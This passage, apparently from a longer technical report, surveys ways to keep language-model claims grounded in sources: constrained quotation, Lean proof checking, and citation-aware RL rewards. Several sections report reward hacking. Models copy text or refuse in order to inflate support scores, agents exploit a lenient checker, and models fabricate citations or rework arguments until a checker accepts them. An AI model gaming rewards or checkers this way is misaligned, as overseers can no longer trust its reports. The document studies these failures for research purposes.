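The constraint made nearly all the quotations genuine. It improved the choice of what to quote much less, and only Mistral-Nemo's exact matches rose by more than about a percentage point. The constraint seems to have done harm in one test, where the prompt also contained four irrelevant passages. The overlap between Mistral-Nemo's quotations and the reference answers (F1) was 51.6% with free quotation but 39.0% with CHyD. This may be because a quotation that begins with words from the wrong passage can only continue in that passage or stop.

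The few false quotations that remained seem to have occurred because the program did not recognise tokens that combined the opening bracket with the first letter of the quotation. When the model wrote such a token, the constraint never switched on. An ordinary text search of the finished answer would catch these cases. CHyD also took about three seconds per answer on average, roughly twice as long as free quotation.

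The text outside the brackets is a bigger problem, because the model still writes it freely. The sentence "The drug cured 51 of 84 patients" could contain two genuine quotations from the pain trial, "51" and "84", and still be false. Requiring whole sentences inside the brackets would prevent this error, but the model could still draw the wrong conclusion in the next sentence.

### Templates filled by code

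For numerical claims, a designer can write templates such as "X% of the trial patients who took the drug reported less pain after Y weeks". The model chooses a template and points to the numbers in the source, and code calculates the percentage and fills in the values. This guarantees the arithmetic and prevents the model from making the wording stronger. But the model can still point to the wrong row of a table, such as the placebo group's, or choose a template that doesn't fit the trial.

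Many model providers also let developers force the output into a fixed schema, often through constrained decoding. A schema can require a date in one field and either "supported" or "unsupported" in another, but it can't make the date or the verdict correct.

### Proofs that a program checks

Machine-checked proof applies the restriction in its strictest form, to every line. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Each line must be an axiom or definition, or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks this. A proof that obeys this local rule at every step also obeys the global rule.

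In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days to write its 13 million lines. Martin explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements on which it depends. Any agent could split a statement into parts or look up which parts still needed a proof. Each proof had its own file, so many agents could work at once. The finished tree contained 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform.

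The later team of 1,000 agents repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. The agents received 60 statements, ending with the theorem itself, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The lead agent's job was to divide the work among the helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They submitted each proof to a common repository, where a grader checked it. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the original, though the lemmas and the list of statements gave it a head start.

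Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at Axiom Math gave dozens of agents an initial blueprint of the proof and directed them for 24 days, and the agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, but 34 were more substantial. For one of these, in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the formal proof uses a different argument. A pipeline that summarised the same articles would have repeated their errors.

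The kernel's check of such a proof depends only on the proof itself, so nobody has to trust that the agent that wrote it was careful or honest. Other agents can use a proved theorem without reading its proof. Correlated errors make panels of reviewing models much weaker than they look, but they don't weaken this check, because agents that share a misconception still can't get an invalid step past a correct kernel.

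### What the kernel does not check

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People usually discover this kind of mistake because they can't prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone added the condition $a = b$, the theorem would become easy to prove, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

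Mismatches are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its new theorems. In around 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

Even reading the statement may not be enough, because its meaning depends on its definitions. Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no general family. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it, since most mistakes in the definitions would presumably have made it false.

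The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus short proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. A newer version fixes the bug, and anyone with a large enough computer can use it to recheck an old proof. According to the Xena post, its author needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

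A correct formal proof also doesn't validate the written argument that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof can still be sound, but someone who reads only the written proof is reading an argument that Lean's kernel has never checked.

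### Translating prose into logic

A program can check ordinary prose in this way only after the prose is translated into a formal language. VeriCoT, a method from 2025, has a model translate each step of its reasoning into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some". The model also lists premises for each step, taken from the source, earlier steps or common sense, and an automatic solver tests whether the step follows from them.

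In the pain trial, a solver could expose the problem with "The drug relieves pain in most patients". The sentence follows from the patient counts only with further premises, for instance that the drug caused the improvement and that the trial patients were typical, so the solver would reject it until someone supplied them. But a model allowed to add common-sense premises might supply these two, and the solver would then accept the sentence. To enforce the rule on unsupported claims, a designer would have to require a source passage for every premise about the subject matter, and someone would still have to check that each passage supports its premise.

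Translation is probably the weak point, as it was in the earlier test that turned users' requests into conditions for a program to check. Mathematical language is unusually precise, yet the 38 OpenAI files still make up 13% of the total. Some of these were probably unfinished formalisations, so 13% isn't a rate of mistranslation.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with rules drawn from a company's documents. Amazon advertises up to 99% accuracy, a best-case figure. Staff can review the rules in advance, which is practical for a refund policy but not for a research pipeline that reads new documents on every run.

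Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in general, so no translator can be faithful to every text. This worst-case result gives no estimate of how often a translator fails on typical sentences. Dates, quantities and explicit rules are probably the best candidates for translation. A phrase such as "significant cost headwinds" has no agreed formal meaning, so a program could only check whatever meaning the translator chose for it.

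### What a restriction costs

A stricter form of output gives a stronger guarantee but excludes more statements, including some valuable ones. The table shows which sentences about the original pain trial each kind of stage could write.

| Sentence | Supported? | Copying only | Template for percentages | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 84 trial patients who took the drug, 51 reported less pain after four weeks. | yes | yes | no | yes |
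| 61% of the trial patients who took the drug reported less pain after four weeks. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The document gives no results for patients who did not take the drug. | yes | no | no | yes |
| The drug relieves pain in most patients. | no | no | no | yes |

The warning about missing results may be the most useful sentence for a reader, but only the stage that writes freely can produce it, and that stage can also produce the unsupported claim about most patients. A template for the warning would help with this trial, but nobody can write templates in advance for every comparison, conflict and gap that a research report might need to mention.

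A designer can use different restrictions for different parts of a report. Code can copy the quotations and calculate the figures, while the model writes only the comparisons and warnings, each next to the passages that support it. The checker or human editor can then focus on the sentences the model wrote freely and on whether the selected passages leave out anything important.

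## Training models to keep to their sources

Templates and copying rules do not protect the comparisons and warnings that a stage has to write in its own words. Developers can try to make those sentences more reliable by training the model to stay within its sources.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most of the work below uses a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. If $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the advantage of answer $i$ is

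$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the designer wanted.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early attempts to train models to cite evidence for their answers. WebGPT searched the web and collected passages to cite, while GopherCite supported its answers with exact quotations. In both projects, people compared answers, and a second model trained to predict their preferences supplied the reward. Human comparisons are expensive, so later projects mostly use automatic checkers that judge whether a source supports a claim.

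FaithRL, from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), runs such a checker on each sentence of a model's reasoning. When the checker flags a sentence, FaithRL cuts the reasoning off there and has the model continue from the sentences before it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trains a medical agent that gets credit for a correct answer only if a check finds that each claim's own citations support it.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way became more accurate, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judging model and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness over the answer reward alone in models of three sizes.

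### Citation-aware rubric rewards

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train search agents on questions that take several steps to answer. An invented example is "Which poet was born in the town where the designer of the Old Mill Bridge died?" The agent has to find the designer, the town and then the poet. A reward that checks only the answer gives full marks to an agent that guesses the poet correctly, even if the agent never looked up the bridge.

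Before training, a language model splits each question into short factual statements with blanks for the missing names. These statements, called rubrics, stay the same throughout training. The example has three:

- [designer] designed the Old Mill Bridge.
- [designer] died in [town].
- [poet] was born in [town].

A judging model then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

1. It looks for a name for each blank. A rubric goes forward only if the response names everyone and everything in it.
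2. It fills in the names and decides whether the pages cited in the response fully support the statement. It sees only the parts of those pages that the agent retrieved, from at most 20 links, so the agent can't gain by citing hundreds of pages.
3. It keeps only the supported rubrics that connect to the final answer through shared names. If the agent has no support for where the designer died, the rubric about the bridge doesn't count, because nothing links it to the poet.

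The rubric score is the share of rubrics that pass all three steps. In the case just described it would be one third.

This check is narrower than the rule on unsupported claims. The rubrics cover only facts in the question, so an unsupported remark elsewhere in the response doesn't lower the reward. The judge also pools all the cited pages, so a response can attach the right page to the wrong sentence without losing reward. *MedAgent-R1*'s requirement that each claim's own citations support it would catch that error.

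### How the rubric score enters the reward

Zhang and colleagues combine the rubric score with a check of the final answer:

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_0 + \alpha R_0 \hat{R}.$$

$R_0$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}$ is the response's rubric score divided by the best rubric score in its group. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.3 in the main experiments.

Suppose a question has ten rubrics and the agent writes four responses. Response B satisfies five rubrics and the best response satisfies eight, so for B, $\hat{R} = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and

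$$R = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.625 = 0.8875.$$

| Invented response | Answer | Rubrics satisfied | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 8 of 10 | 1 | +0.91 |
| B | correct | 5 of 10 | 0.8875 | +0.62 |
| C | correct | 0 of 10 | 0.7 | +0.14 |
| D | wrong | 8 of 10 | 0 | −1.66 |

D gets zero reward however well its statements are cited, because $R_0$ multiplies both terms. That zero lowers the average enough to give C a positive advantage, so training makes C more likely even though it satisfies no rubrics. If D had been correct, the average would have been about 0.90 and C would have become less likely. The reward therefore encourages citation most on questions the agent usually gets right.

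Dividing by the best score in the group also means that a correct response with only two supported rubrics gets the full reward if no other response has more. An agent that finds no evidence and admits it gets 0, while a lucky guess gets at least 0.7. A pipeline that follows the rule needs agents trained with a higher reward for admitting they found no evidence than for guessing.

### Results and ablations

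The agents were two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first imitated 832 example searches and then trained on 2,234 questions. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy, averaged over four tests of difficult web search, with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

| Training of the smaller agent | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7 |
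| Full rubric reward | 36.6 |
| Without the step that looks for names | 34.3 |
| Without the connection step | 31.9 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Multiplying by $R_0$ was essential, because the agent did worse than it had before reinforcement learning when wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that many groups contain few correct answers early in training, so some wrong but well-cited answers get a positive advantage. The weight $\alpha$ also had to be moderate. Average accuracy was 30.8% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 32.4% with $\alpha = 0.5$.

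Accuracy doesn't show whether the agents' statements were supported. For the larger agent, Zhang and colleagues also counted rubrics on a set of questions that every version had solved, which averaged 10.1 rubrics each.

| Training of the larger agent | All names given | Also supported | Also connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
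| Full rubric reward | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

After imitation training, the cited pages supported 78% of the statements for which the agent gave all the names. That share fell to 71% with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, and was 80% with the rubric reward. Most of the rubric reward's improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came from undoing the harm that method had caused. Even the best version fully satisfied only about half of the rubrics.

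The judging model agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 rubrics. The rubrics came from only ten runs, all by the agent before reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge handles responses from an agent trained against it.

### Separate credit for searching and answering

An agent may find the right page and then misread it. Under GRPO, the good search gets the same negative advantage as the bad answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, show how this can remove the incentive to find evidence. Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts at a question, and a fraction $p$ of them retrieve text containing the answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantages of those attempts add up to

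$$\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the accuracy of the attempts that retrieved the answer minus the accuracy of the others. If the model can answer equally well from parametric knowledge, $\Delta$ is zero, and finding the evidence earns no credit overall.

Their method keeps the reward but adjusts the advantage of each part of an attempt by up to 10%. The table shows the largest adjustments, starting from an advantage of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one.

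| Attempt | Searches up to the first hit | Other searches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the answer and gave it | +1.05 | +0.99 | +1.10 |
| Found the answer but gave a wrong one | −0.95 | −1.02 | −1.10 |
| Missed findable evidence but answered correctly | (none) | +0.98 | +0.99 |
| Missed the evidence and answered wrongly | (none) | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the document collection doesn't contain the answer, the program leaves correct answers from memory out of the update. If evidence was available, a correct answer from memory keeps at least 99% of its credit, so the method mainly encourages good searching and hardly discourages relying on memory. With adjustments of up to 15%, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training in one test, and with no limit, training collapsed.

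The main measure is the share of questions for which the agent both retrieved text containing the answer and answered correctly. The table averages seven sets of questions, and the last column gives the first as a share of all correct answers. (The two percentages come from a lenient check of correctness.)

| Model and training | Correct, with the answer retrieved (%) | Share of correct answers (%) |
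|---|---|---|
| 3B model before training | 23.8 | 75.0 |
| 3B, Search-R1 | 30.2 | 76.9 |
| 3B, separate credit | 42.8 | 93.4 |
| 30B model before training | 39.7 | 89.3 |
| 30B, Search-R1 | 44.3 | 92.3 |
| 30B, separate credit | 52.2 | 94.1 |

Strict accuracy was also higher than Search-R1's, by 5.7 points for the small model and 6.3 points for the large one. Liu and colleagues stress that Search-R1 can improve accuracy while weakening the connection between its answers and the evidence. On one set of 125 questions, the share of correct answers with retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%, though the average over all seven sets rose slightly.

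"Supported" here means only that the answer's words appeared somewhere in the retrieved text. A passage can mention a name without supporting the claim about it, and an agent can retrieve the right passage and still answer from memory. The training signal uses the same word match, so part of the improvement on this measure comes from training directly on it. For the small model, nearly all of the improvement came from finding the answer more often. When the retrieved text contained the answer, the model's accuracy barely changed (66.0% to 66.2%).

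### Rewards for reports and for choosing sources

A research report has no single correct answer to check it against, so DeepRubric (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence first. A model breaks a topic into smaller questions, finds documents that answer them, and writes both the research task and its grading criteria from that material. Meeting the criteria accounts for 50% of the reward, format for 20%, citations for 20%, and using the search tools for 10%.

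Whether sources support and are relevant to the claims determines only 60% of the citation score, or 12% of the whole reward. The rest of the citation score depends on form, such as citing at least six sources and spreading them through the text. The support test is also lenient. The judge's instructions allow a rating of "fully supported" when most of a statement's information is in the source, and "partially supported" when a small part contradicts the source. A partially supported claim still earns two thirds of the credit if its source is relevant. A model could therefore do well on this reward while regularly adding small unsupported details.

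The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.3 on three tests of research reports. DR Tulu, a similar model trained on rubrics that start from the question, scored 68.2 but needed about 13 times as much computing time for reinforcement learning. On a test with scientific questions, the DeepRubric model's citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 during reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 61.4 to 72.2.

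Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria directly by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with false ones. The original scored higher than the altered version in all but 46 cases, compared with all but 99 when the criteria were written from the question and search results. Each task has only seven criteria on average, so a false statement can easily go unnoticed if none of them covers it.

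AttriCite (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. A model searches for the source of a citation that was removed from a scientific paper, and it gets 1 if it picks the paper that the author cited and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, a model with 4 billion parameters picked the right paper 59.8% of the time, up from 49.4%. On biomedical papers, which it wasn't trained on, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. The model can select only papers that its search returned, so it can't invent a reference. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the chosen paper supports the sentence. The model gets 0 for picking a different paper that supports the sentence equally well, and if the original author cited the wrong paper, the model gets 1 for picking it too.

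### Copying and saying little

When a model raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted, researchers call it reward hacking. The obvious reward for the rule on unsupported claims is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts, and Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how easily training exploits it. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, $s_a$ the share for sentences in the model's own words, and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

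$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

In one dataset, people marked 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences as unsupported. At those rates, a model that went from copying nothing to copying everything would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without getting any more reliable at writing its own sentences.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and then tried two common remedies: a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour (a KL penalty) and a penalty for copying. The table shows results on one set of questions, in percent except for length. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

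| | Before training | Support reward | With KL penalty | With copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Words copied | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Average length in words | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals to answer | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |
| Exact-match accuracy | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

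Every version scored higher on support but gave fewer correct answers. With the plain reward, the model mostly copied short fragments. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying but more than doubled the refusals. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions.

A model that copies sentences from its sources follows the rule, and an extraction stage should do exactly that. But a program can copy sentences more reliably than a trained model and with less computation. If a developer is training a stage to compare or interpret its sources, a model that only copies them isn't doing the task.

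Pham and colleagues propose crediting each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, and the passages support it but the question alone does not. Training then compares it with all the other sentences written for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. In tests with four models on five sets of questions, this typically cut the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by 38%. The models also wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. The copying test checks only for matching words, so a very close paraphrase still earns credit.

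### Abstaining

A support reward can teach a model to refuse too often, because a refusal contains few claims that could fail the check. The sentence-level method has the opposite problem because it gives refusals no reward. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the model stopped refusing some questions that the passages did not answer. On those questions, a judging model preferred the original model's refusals. A pipeline needs a reward for refusing when, and only when, the documents lack the answer, so the training data must include such questions and label them correctly. Pham and colleagues suggest adding such a reward but did not test one.

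### Exploiting the checker

An automatic checker that accepts some unsupported claims becomes less reliable during training, because the model learns to produce more of the claims the checker wrongly accepts. Comparing the checker's scores with human ones can reveal this. In one test by Pham and colleagues, an automatic judge that was not used in training found that the sentence-level method cut unsupported sentences from 27.9% to 17.4%. Human annotators working on the same model and kind of question found a smaller drop, from 33.2% to 24.8%. The gain was therefore real, but the judge may have accepted some new sentences that people would have rejected. The results may also differ because the judge and the annotators assessed different sentences.

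Clearer evidence of exploitation came when Zhang and colleagues removed the connection step from the rubric reward. The agents then learned to find people and places that matched individual statements but had nothing to do with the final answer.

Invented citations may have a similar cause. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more after this training than before it. A simple scoring model that used only the surface features of citations scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This is consistent with evaluators rewarding citations without opening them. But the trained models may simply have followed the request more often, and Naboulsi concludes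 that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study did not change the reward during training.

Not every reward of this kind leads to gaming. *ReFIne* (2025) rewards a model for referring back to earlier sections of its own output. A judging model classed between 91.8% and 98.0% of these references as using the earlier section's content.

### Penalising citations that follow planted text

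None of these rewards tests whether the model used the source it cites. Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers did not make citations more faithful, and they suggest using their planting probe as a training signal. A program would plant a few of the answer's words in an uncited passage and lower the reward if the citation moved to that passage. This requires an extra run for each planted phrase but no judging model. Khan and Bhuyan have not trained a model this way.

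The penalty would be easy to avoid. A model that always cited the first passage would never follow planted words unless the program planted them there. A check that the cited passage supports the claim would rule this out, but a model that post-rationalizes carefully would pass both tests. The penalty could help against misleading web pages by making citations harder to redirect, but it would not make them a faithful record of what the model used.

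### Training several stages together

All the models above work alone. A limited literature search found no experiment that trains several stages at once to obey the local rule, or that tests whether a model trained to obey it at one stage also obeys it at another.

Some projects train several stages together, but for goals other than keeping claims tied to sources. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a component that rewrites the question, one that selects documents and one that writes the answer. All three share a reward based on how closely the final answer matches a reference answer. *PARM* (2026) scores each stage's output by whether the whole pipeline succeeds. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) adds separate rewards for individual stages, such as one for covering the relevant evidence. *Assembling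 the CREW* (2026) rewards agents for improving a shared draft about related research.

A shared reward for correct answers can teach a stage to add claims that aren't in its sources. Suppose someone asks which company makes the drug in the pain trial. The name isn't in the trial document, but the summariser correctly adds it from memory and the writer repeats it. Both get the full reward, so the summariser becomes more likely to add remembered facts next time.

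Rewarding the stages when the final report's claims are supported by its sources would prevent this, but it would give some stages the wrong credit. A summariser that invented a figure would go unpenalised if the writer left the figure out, and if the writer faithfully repeated it, both would be penalised. Rewarding each stage separately, by comparing its output with its own inputs, would assign the blame correctly. The summariser would also need a penalty for dropping qualifications, because the comparison would still miss harmful omissions such as Ann Lee's quarrel with the chairman. The details of the reward would have to differ between stages, since an extractor should copy its input but an analyst that only copied would be useless.

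Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of training carries over to new material. The sentence-level method also reduced unsupported sentences on three sets of questions outside its training data, and AttriCite improved on biomedical papers after training on computer science. In both cases, the model was doing the same task on new texts. Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing a new task. Their agents wrote better research reports after training on short-answer questions, but the report scores measured qualities such as insight and readability, not whether sources supported the claims.

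A later stage also reads different material, often a summary in which another model has already dropped the hedges. A direct test would be to train a model only as a summariser, use it as the writer, and count the unsupported claims it adds to its input. The control would be a writer without that training, working from the same summaries.
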